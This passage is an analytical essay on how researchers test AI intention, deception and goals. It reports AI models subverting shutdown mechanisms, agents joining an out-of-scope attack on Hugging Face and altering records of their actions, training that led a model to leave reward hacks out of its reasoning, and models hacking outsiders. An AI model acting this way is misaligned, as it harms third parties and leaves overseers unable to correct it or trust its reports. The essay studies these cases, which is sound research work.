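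The recommender example shows why ties matter. Once the user is certain to watch, every policy scores 1, including the one that shows addictive content. An optimal algorithm might keep showing that content because no other policy scores higher, and the behavioural test would then miss its intention. It might also switch from addictive content to the user's favourite genre just after an experimenter changed something irrelevant, and the test would then find an intention that doesn't exist. The second condition excludes both cases by assumption. People seldom face exact ties, because most actions take some effort, but an algorithm trained only on watching time gets no extra reward for choosing the easier of two policies.

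### Causal models in robust agents

An evaluator who tests behaviour uses her own causal model of the situation, and her verdict may be wrong if the system's model differs, as Louis's did. Robust optimality is a strong assumption, but it would remove this difficulty. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. The evaluator and the system would then have roughly the same model.

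The proof recovers the system's causal model from the points at which its decisions change. Suppose an inspector has to label machine parts as good or faulty, with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, and she labels every part good. An experimenter then breaks some of the parts at random and tells her what share he has broken. If she always chooses the better label, she will switch to "faulty" when more than half the parts are faulty. Suppose she switches when the broken share passes 37.5%. If p is the ordinary rate of faults, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so the experimenter can work out that p = 0.2 without asking her for the rate.

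Changes to other variables reveal what causes what. Parts may often be faulty when the furnace thermometer reads high. The inspector should expect more faults if the experimenter heats the furnace, but not if he only tampers with the thermometer. An inspector who responds correctly to both changes must have the information that heat causes the faults and the reading doesn't.

Richens and Everitt show that, except in finely balanced special cases, the best policies under all such changes and random mixtures of them determine the whole causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that affect utility. They also consider imperfect systems, whose regret is the gap between their expected utility and the best possible. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may not be recovered.

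The theorem offers less support for measuring intention than it seems to. It covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, like the inspector's, whose labels don't change the parts. An intended outcome has to lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the theorem excludes the tasks in which intention arises. Richens and Everitt expect they can extend it to those tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also applies only to systems that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and most trained systems can't.

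Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the system's policy, not that any particular part of the network stores that model. This would satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist would also want evidence from the activations.

### Variables, competence and timing

Like the measures of goals, these definitions depend on the researcher's choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches the five. If the causal model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him, because guaranteeing his death would not stop the trolley. If the model has a single variable for the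 death, and the death stops the trolley, the bystander intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. We can ask a person whether they can imagine this, but for a network, the researcher would need to know how finely it distinguishes events.

Finding a minimal subset of variables also takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Twenty variables have over a million subsets, and the search may have to check many of them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is intractable but point out that it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

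Mistakes by real systems also make the behavioural test harder to interpret. If an agent carries on after a guarantee should have removed its reason for acting, it may never have intended the outcome, or it may have failed to notice the guarantee or work out what followed from it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to separate effort from ability. They corrected for ability, but the behavioural test has no similar correction.

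Some systems may also lack the beliefs that intention requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses Antony Duff's legal definition, on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns which actions tend to earn reward without learning to predict their effects. If it earns reward for a result, it could be said to want that result. But it has no model of the consequences of its actions, so it is doubtful whether it believes that its action might bring the result about. Such an agent may still pass a behavioural test after retraining, because it learns to stop favouring an action that no longer earns extra reward.

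Ward and colleagues' definition has a separate problem with timing, because it allows only one decision. They can represent a long task by treating the choice of a whole policy as that decision, but the definition then explains only why the system follows that policy, not why it deleted a particular file three hours into the task, when it may have had reasons that it didn't have at the start. Ashton requires that an agent have the intention at the moment it acts, as a court would.

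A yes-or-no judgment of intention may also be too coarse for systems that act partly at random. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for probabilistic agents, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm.

### Plans and commitments

Michael Bratman explains intention mainly in terms of plans. A person who intends to fly from London to Los Angeles tomorrow has decided to go, so she starts to work out how to get to the airport and rules out a meeting in Shenzhen that day, though she may still want to do both. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in defining intention as "choice with commitment". It lists several roles of intentions: they give the agent problems to solve, they limit which other intentions it can adopt, and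 the agent tracks whether its attempts succeed.

Ward and colleagues set most of this aside. They define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. An agent could meet their definition without being committed to anything, even if it recalculated the best action from scratch at every moment and abandoned its plan whenever it found a slightly better one.

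Commitment can even make an agent fail the behavioural test. Suppose an agent has settled on a plan to get a report to a client by Friday and doesn't reconsider its plans over small matters. If someone tells it that a colleague will certainly deliver the report, it may finish the job anyway, because it no longer considers whether the job is worth doing. Under the test, it would then count as having no intention to deliver the report, even though it is more committed to that aim than most agents would be.

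An evaluator could test for commitment separately. She could let the agent's first attempt fail and see whether it tries again, or offer it a slightly better task halfway through and see whether it switches. She could also give it a second task that conflicts with the first and see whether it notices the conflict before it starts. These tests measure the agent's behavior over time, so they need a model with more than one decision.

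## Testing what trained systems intended

Ward and colleagues had to simplify their formal definition of intention to test the behaviour of CoinRun agents and GPT-4. They guaranteed a single outcome and checked whether the system then acted differently.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. By default the coin is always at the right end, so behaviour in training can't show whether an agent is trying to reach the coin or just the end of the level.

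Lauro Langosco and colleagues separated getting the coin from reaching the end of the level by placing a coin directly in front of a trained agent. The agent ignored it and ran on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had not intended to get the coin, because its behaviour didn't change even when the coin was almost guaranteed. Other agents, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level when a coin was right in front of them, which is evidence that they did intend to get it.

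The first result doesn't rule out that the agent wanted both the coin and the end of the level. Such an agent would keep running once the coin was guaranteed, just as Louis would still plant his bomb if only one of the two deaths were certain. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to guarantee every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible. They therefore claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for what the agent did. The coin was probably no part of the reason, because the agent also ignored coins elsewhere in the level.

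### GPT-4 and the ambulance

With a language model, the experimenter can fix an outcome by writing in the prompt that it has already happened. In one of Ward and colleagues' prompts, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number immediately and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic, and gave the dose. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

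A simpler explanation is that any sensible continuation of the text would leave out advice to call an ambulance that is already coming, but this doesn't explain why the advice about aspirin changed too. That change makes more sense if the first answer left out anything that might have delayed the call.

Another of their demonstrations includes a control. They instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice. When the question suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 kept hinting at a banana. The two questions differ by one word, and GPT-4 stopped hinting only when that word achieved its goal. The heart attack example has no such control. A suitable one would be a sentence of similar length that doesn't affect whether help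 is coming, such as "I am sitting on the sofa."

Ward and colleagues present single replies, and they count any difference in meaning as a change of policy. Since a model's replies vary from run to run, a proper test would repeat each prompt many times and compare how often the advice appears.

### When naming the content changes the answer

One of their examples gives an absurd result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, it follows from the test that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

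Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named it, so the added sentence changed its beliefs. In that case it was like Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without knowing the man was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They say that it may then have taught the user intentionally. But GPT-4 may still have aimed only to provide a translation and foreseen that the user would learn from it, which would be oblique intent at most.

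The test fails here because the added sentence both guarantees an outcome and names the content. Further prompts could separate these effects.

| Sentence added to the request | Names the content? | Guarantees the user's knowledge? | GPT-4's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Translates |
| "I already know how to make C-4." | Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| "This text is about making C-4." | Yes | No | Not tested |
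| "I already know everything in this text." | No | Yes | Not tested |

If GPT-4 refused the third request and accepted the fourth, then naming the content caused the refusal, and there would be no evidence that it wanted to teach the user anything. To decide between the two readings of this intention test, the experimenter would also have to measure what GPT-4 believed the text was before anyone named it. She could ask another instance, or train a probe on the activations of a model she can inspect.

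The same problem affects every test that works through a prompt. An intervention in a causal diagram changes only the chosen variable's equation, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the model information about the user and the situation. Even the news that an ambulance is coming suggests that someone else has taken the symptoms seriously, which might be a reason to discuss aspirin.

### Deception as belief plus intention

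In "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Lying requires only asserting something one believes to be false, so a lie that nobody believes isn't deception, while a true but misleading statement can be.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns such a definition into a program for small simulated games, in which the causal model is known. For each setting, the program checks whether four things hold:

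1. The first agent intends to influence the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes a certain claim.
3. The first agent does not believe it.
4. The claim is false.

If all four conditions hold in any setting, the first agent's policy is deceptive. In two example games, agents trained with this check learned the best honest policy. An alternative method, which removed the incentive to influence the other agent, worked in one game but learned nothing in the other, because influencing the other agent was the only way to gain anything. Since the check allows honest influence, it can preserve useful behaviour that a rule against all influence would prevent.

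With a real language model, researchers have to measure the first and third conditions, and errors in either measurement affect the result. Suppose the airline's chatbot gives 1,000 false answers about refunds, of which 100 are deceptive and 900 are honest mistakes (all numbers here are invented). A belief probe detects 80% of the cases in which the chatbot disbelieves its answer, and wrongly indicates disbelief in 10% of the rest. A test of intention detects 70% of the cases in which the chatbot intends the customer to believe the answer, which include the honest mistakes. If the errors are independent, the combined check catches 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 of the deceptive answers. It also flags 900 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 63 honest mistakes, so more than half of the answers it flags are not deceptive.

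The test of intention can't reduce the proportion of false accusations here, because an honest chatbot also intends the customer to believe what it says. Only the belief probe separates the two groups. If a chatbot knows its answer is false but just wants to end the conversation, the verdict depends on the test of intention instead. The two tests' errors may not be independent. In the C-4 example, one mistake about what GPT-4 believed would distort both measurements.

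Some definitions avoid this difficulty by leaving intention out. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require only that a system systematically produce false beliefs while pursuing some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same short title takes its definition from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. These definitions are easier to apply, but they would count the chatbot whose only goal is to end conversations as deceptive if its quick answers regularly misled customers.

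### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, reported that some language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them did this, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some commentators took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

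Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous, not because they wanted to survive. The prompt included instructions to complete the tasks and to allow a shutdown, but didn't make clear which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. A model that wanted to survive would have no reason to stop resisting when its instructions became clearer, unless it also cared about obeying them.

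Palisade replied with stricter prompts of its own. In one, it told the model that it must allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Such prompts reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, which describes tests of o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. Confusion about priorities therefore explains a good deal of the resistance but probably not all of it. In the remaining cases, the model failed to follow a clear instruction, and developers have reason to fix that whatever the motive.

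The remaining cases don't establish a survival motive either, because both sides varied the wording of the instruction, and neither change bears directly on the purpose of the resistance. The table lists the changes that would. Researchers have made the first two, and the last two apply Ward and colleagues' test.

| Change | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| State that the shutdown takes priority over the task | Whether the model was confused about which instruction to follow |
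| Move the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions | Whether the apparent source of the instruction matters |
| Guarantee that someone else will finish the task | Whether the model resisted in order to get the task done |
| Guarantee that the model will run again later, but on different work | Whether the model resisted in order to keep running |

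If a model stopped resisting shutdown only after the third change, it was resisting in order to finish its task. If it stopped only after the fourth, that would be evidence that it aimed to keep running for some other reason. Each guarantee would need a control, as in the C-4 example, because a prompt about the model's future might also make it suspect a test.

The second change, putting the instruction in the system prompt, unexpectedly made models consistently less likely to obey it. Developers generally intend models to give system prompt instructions more weight, so a model that simply deferred to the higher authority should have obeyed more often. The result doesn't fit a stable wish to survive either, since a shutdown is equally final wherever the instruction appears. Palisade acknowledged, in a statement quoted in The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, that it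 had no "robust explanations" for the behaviour.

### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

Models that reason before they act often write down their reasons for acting, which can make experiments seem unnecessary. The largest collection of these written reasons comes from July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

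*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines why the agents joined. METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive they found, so one agent could have several.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the program that would score them | 97 |
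| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For roughly 60% of the agents, the main motive was learning about the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was finding solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might look for records to learn about the scorer.

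The reasoning text also makes it unlikely that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none that concluded it was part of the task. One agent's stated reason for going ahead was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is much better evidence than the attack alone, which might have resulted from a misunderstanding.

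The agents' motives for studying the scorer make sense only in light of a false belief. They had already found a way to produce the answers the test required, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An evaluator with a correct causal model of the test would see no reason for the agents to study the scorer, because they could have just submitted their answers. To explain their behavior, her model has to include the check they imagined.

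The text has limits as evidence, however. METR did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. Its analysis agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they misrepresented some of the evidence. Many of the attacking agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

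An agent's actions can support or undermine the motive it states in writing. Some agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and some of these took part in experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success. Their participation is stronger evidence of that motive than their words alone, although several thought they had already failed and so had less to lose. Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the group.

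The closest case to a natural version of the test involved a coordinating agent that hoped Hugging Face's systems also hosted the software it was supposed to break into. When other agents found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if that hope had been its reason. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. A proper experiment would be to tell fresh copies of the agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still joined the attack. METR couldn't do this with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

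### Training that changes what models write

Reasoning text is a poor guide to a model's motives if training has taught the model what not to write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes evidence of this from *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on the model of that name. Google studied a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model had opportunities for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

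The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning text at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so someone who monitored only the words would have thought that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

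In a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training reinforces whatever earns a higher score, so it could make a phrase rarer even if the model never represented that someone was reading.

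A model's silence about a motive is weak evidence that the motive is absent, at least if training has penalised mentioning it. An admission is usually better evidence, because training rarely rewards a model for incriminating itself. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but made little attempt to alter their reasoning, which METR suggests may be because OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning text. Future models may be less candid. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when asked to, and a model with that ability could also use it without being asked.

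Researchers can also study motive by changing a model's beliefs and observing its choices, which doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. In "Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates" (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for models that had come to care about pleasing whatever grades them. They took copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents about what the grader liked and what some other authority, such as users or the law, liked. If later copies were more inclined to side with the grader, reinforcement learning had probably made the model care more about the grader's approval.

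*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, found no such shift in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's training may not have produced the motive. But a negative result is informative only if the documents changed what the model believed about its grader, so this method also relies on measuring beliefs.

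### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known criticism of this field. It compares studies of scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Many researchers at the time reported that chimpanzees could combine signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of these projects, later studied films of his chimpanzee and concluded that Nim, as it was called, had mostly been copying or responding to its teachers.

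Summerfield and colleagues argue that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They warn that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes and recommend more rigorous methods.

The charge of relying on anecdotes fits Ward and colleagues' demonstrations with GPT-4, which rest on a handful of replies, but not Palisade's experiments, which used many trials and varied instructions. The talk of a survival drive that followed those experiments, though, attributed too much to the models. The Hugging Face attack was a real event with real victims, so it can't be dismissed as the product of a contrived story. But METR's account of why the agents joined is still largely descriptive, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against naming a motive without checking it.

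*Trilemma* defends such labels on the grounds that they improve forecasts. This answers the charge of overattribution only if the forecasts are better than those from a simpler explanation. Terrace's critics and supporters could both predict that Nim would sign when it wanted food. They disagreed about whether crediting Nim with grammar improved the prediction.

The lack of a theory is easier to remedy. Researchers can use Ward and colleagues' definition to predict which guarantees should stop a behaviour and which should not, so an experiment can prove an attribution wrong. An experimenter with access to a model can also restart it from the same point a thousand times and change one sentence. Terrace couldn't do the equivalent with Nim, which would have meant returning him to the moment before a sign and removing the teacher from the room.

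## Whether disagreements about risk come from different measures

Two people can study the same AI model and disagree about whether it has dangerous goals. They may disagree about the facts, or they may agree about the facts but mean different things by "goal". William James described an argument of the second kind in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. People arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to disagree about once they choose what "going round" means. He does go round it if the phrase means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it.

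### A substitution test

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), Chalmers turned James's remedy into a general method: ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. For disputes about AI risk, the method has three steps:

1. Write down what each side measures, and in which situations.
2. Replace both measures with one that both sides accept for the question at hand.
3. Ask each side what the agreed measure will show.

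Suppose two auditors disagree about whether a model wants to avoid shutdown. One had the model choose between pairs of outcomes and found that it ranked staying in operation highly. The other told the model that someone else would finish its task and found that it stopped resisting shutdown. They agree to run the model 1,000 times, telling it each time that someone else will finish its task, and count how often it disables the shutdown program.

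If both auditors expect the same count and their other predictions also match, their dispute was verbal. If they expect different counts because they interpret the earlier results differently, the dispute is evidential, and the 1,000 runs should settle it. If they agree on the count but disagree about what next year's model will do when it manages its own servers, the dispute is predictive, because nobody can run that test yet.

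The agreed measure has to cover what worried the two sides. If the auditors agreed to count only how often the model says it wants to survive, they might agree on the count and still disagree about the danger. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would be a reasonable substitute in some disputes, provided both sides accept the same list of outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard would expect the two sides to have trouble agreeing on that list, because one can always describe a goal in more detail. But the two sides only need to agree on a measure for one question, which is easier than agreeing on what a goal is.

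### Whether training produces hidden goals

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave this worry its modern form. It defines an optimiser by what happens inside it, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

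This definition and the behavioural measures can classify the same system in opposite ways. A thermostat can get the maximum goal-directedness score for keeping a room comfortable, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. A chess program that searches thousands of moves using a useless scoring rule is an optimiser, even if it wins no more often than a program that moves at random.

Joe Carlsmith's report "Scheming AIs" (2023) asks whether training will produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One of its arguments, as Belrose and Pope (2024) quote it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, has four steps:

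1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the training episode, because it will earn high reward as a means to that goal.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models sophisticated enough to scheme and trained with the methods of the time.

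Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. Networks trained this way learn to add numbers they haven't seen. But a table of answers could get all 992 sums right and contain anything for the rest. If training picked at random among the tables that fit, the network would get only about one in 20,000 of the unseen sums right, because there are 19,999 possible answers.

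Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that had near-perfect accuracy on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that scored 98.5%. The number of bad solutions is therefore a poor guide to which solution training will find.

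The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the difficulty. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a random chord across the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if she picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if she picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if she picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The answers differ because each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely.

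Counting possible networks raises the same problem. Many settings of the weights can compute the same simple function, so simple functions make up a larger share of the total when we count settings than when we count functions. A defender of Carlsmith's conclusion could therefore argue that whatever leads networks to compact rules for addition will also lead them to a compact, general method of searching for plans, which could serve almost any goal. This is a better argument, but it depends on what training favours rather than on how many schemers are possible.

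Belrose and Pope, by contrast, think the evidence on what training favours makes scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This argument can prove only so much, because a later model organism from Sheshadri and colleagues, which flattered Anthropic's researchers, shows that networks can learn to react to a subtle cue when training rewards it. It is still unclear whether they will do so when nobody intends it.

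A commenter on the essay objects that friendly goals will be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable way of counting. The essay's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replies that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution readily produces intelligent animals with legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train models.

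### Goal realism

One way to rescue the argument, which Belrose and Pope consider, is to count goals instead of functions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested assigning equal probabilities only to variables that explain the others. According to Carlsmith, some writers talk as if a model had a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine" that would pursue whatever was in the slot. If models worked like this, the goal would explain the behaviour, and counting goals might be legitimate.

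Belrose and Pope reject "goal realism", the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. In their view, which they call goal reductionism and which is close to Dennett's, an AI learns many habits that different contexts activate, and "goal" is a label that people put on some of the resulting patterns. They argue that giving a network a separate slot for its goal would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it ever received another one. The trained agents described earlier give reductionism some support. The maze network seemed to have several goals that depended on the maze, and nobody isolated a separate goal in the Sokoban agent.

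They also argue that an objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. Suppose a hospital's planning program asks a language model for many plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough plans, the program will find ones that the classifier misjudges, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a brilliant scheme to prevent lawsuits, such as hacking the classifier. That seems right, but patients would still go without surgery, so showing that the program doesn't scheme isn't enough to show that it's safe.

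Belrose and Pope also discuss Jerry Fodor's question of whether natural selection produced frogs that aim at flies or frogs that aim at small black dots. A frog in a pond full of flies does equally well either way. They reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good answer for frogs in that pond. But if somebody scatters lead pellets in front of a frog, it matters a great deal whether its brain reacts to flies or to dots, and arguments about AI risk are mostly about situations unlike those in training.

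Belrose later called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative". Anyone who rejects equal weighting should reject the counting argument, whatever goals are. The table groups the premises of the wider case for scheming by how much they depend on goals being distinct internal objects.

| Premise | Does it require a distinct internal goal? |
|---|---|
| Policies that behave alike in training can behave differently elsewhere | No. The CoinRun agents showed this through behaviour alone |
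| A model with a long-term goal would behave well in training as a means to it | Partly. Something in the model has to connect the goal, the training and the plan, but not through a separate slot |
| Training selects goals roughly in proportion to how many there are | Yes, if Huemer's rule is the justification. Any other justification requires evidence about what training favours |
| The goal will guide the model once nobody can stop it | No. A stable pattern of behaviour would be enough, though an internal goal might explain the stability |

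Carlsmith's report also contains arguments that depend on the path training takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early in training because pursuing that goal happens to earn reward. Later it learns that it is in training and realises that good behaviour will protect the goal. Rejecting equal weighting doesn't refute this argument. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether models acquire long-term goals before or after they understand their training.

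For the substitution test, both sides could drop the term "hidden goal" and ask whether a model trained by ordinary methods will behave well whenever it expects oversight and cause serious harm when it expects to get away with it. Carlsmith gave this kind of outcome substantial weight, while Belrose and Pope saw very little reason to expect it. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agrees with them and calls the arguments for deceptive alignment "flimsy". The dispute is therefore only partly about whether to call a stable pattern of harmful behaviour a "goal". The two sides also disagree about the evidence for which solutions training favours, and in their predictions of how future models will behave when they could escape.

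### Whether danger requires coherent goals

The classic argument that AI is dangerous starts from instrumental goals. Whatever a system's ultimate goal is, money, computing power and continued operation usually help achieve it, so the system has a reason to acquire them and to resist people who would take them away. Hägele and colleagues, however, found that models' errors become less consistent as the models reason for longer. They therefore expect AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than the systems consistently pursue a goal nobody intended.

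The two sides may mean different things by "danger." An accident can kill many people without anyone intending it, and a system can single-mindedly pursue a harmless goal. Both sides can agree that AI without coherent goals could do serious damage, but they differ about how that damage will change in response to what people do.

| What the evaluator does | Harm from a stable goal | Harm from accidents |
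|---|---|---|
| Repeats the situation many times | The harms promote the same outcome | The harms vary, and many promote nothing |
| Blocks the usual route | The system finds another route to the same outcome | That harm stops, and any new one is unrelated |
| Makes detection less likely | Harm becomes more frequent | Frequency stays about the same |
| Adds a second safeguard | The system looks for actions that pass both | The second catches many of the harms that the first missed |

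The last row has the largest practical consequences. Suppose a hypothetical system takes 1,000 harmful actions a year. If the actions are accidental, and two safeguards each catch 90% of them and fail independently, the first misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those. If the system can work out which harmful actions pass both safeguards and takes only those, all 1,000 get through.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit either picture well. The agents all focused on the program that would score them, which gave their behaviour a common direction, and they found ways around obstacles. But that focus came from the task OpenAI had set them. The instrumental argument therefore seems right that a goal can lead a system to seek access it shouldn't have, though the goal can be as modest as a good score on the current test.

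Companies have had to take public positions on this question. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter from Anthropic to Congress. Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were a result of "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

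Both explanations could be true, because a configuration error could explain how a model got access to other people's systems without explaining why it attacked them. An agreed measure would help. Anthropic and its critics could fix the configuration, leave a different forbidden route open in a simulated network, and count how often the model takes it. If it rarely does, the configuration was most of the problem. If it often does, and tries other routes when that one closes, both sides would have to explain its behaviour, whether or not they called the cause a goal.

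Critics of the accident view point out that AI companies compete over how long a task their agents can complete, and an agent whose errors kept pulling it in different directions couldn't complete long tasks. That is a fair point about success, but Hägele and colleagues' finding is about failures. The remaining dispute is mostly about predicting whether the rare failures of much more capable systems will vary from one to the next or tend toward the same outcome.

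### What supports a claim of low risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and an assessment of how it trained these models and how they behave. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It also claims that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if unnoticed, pervasive misalignment existed.

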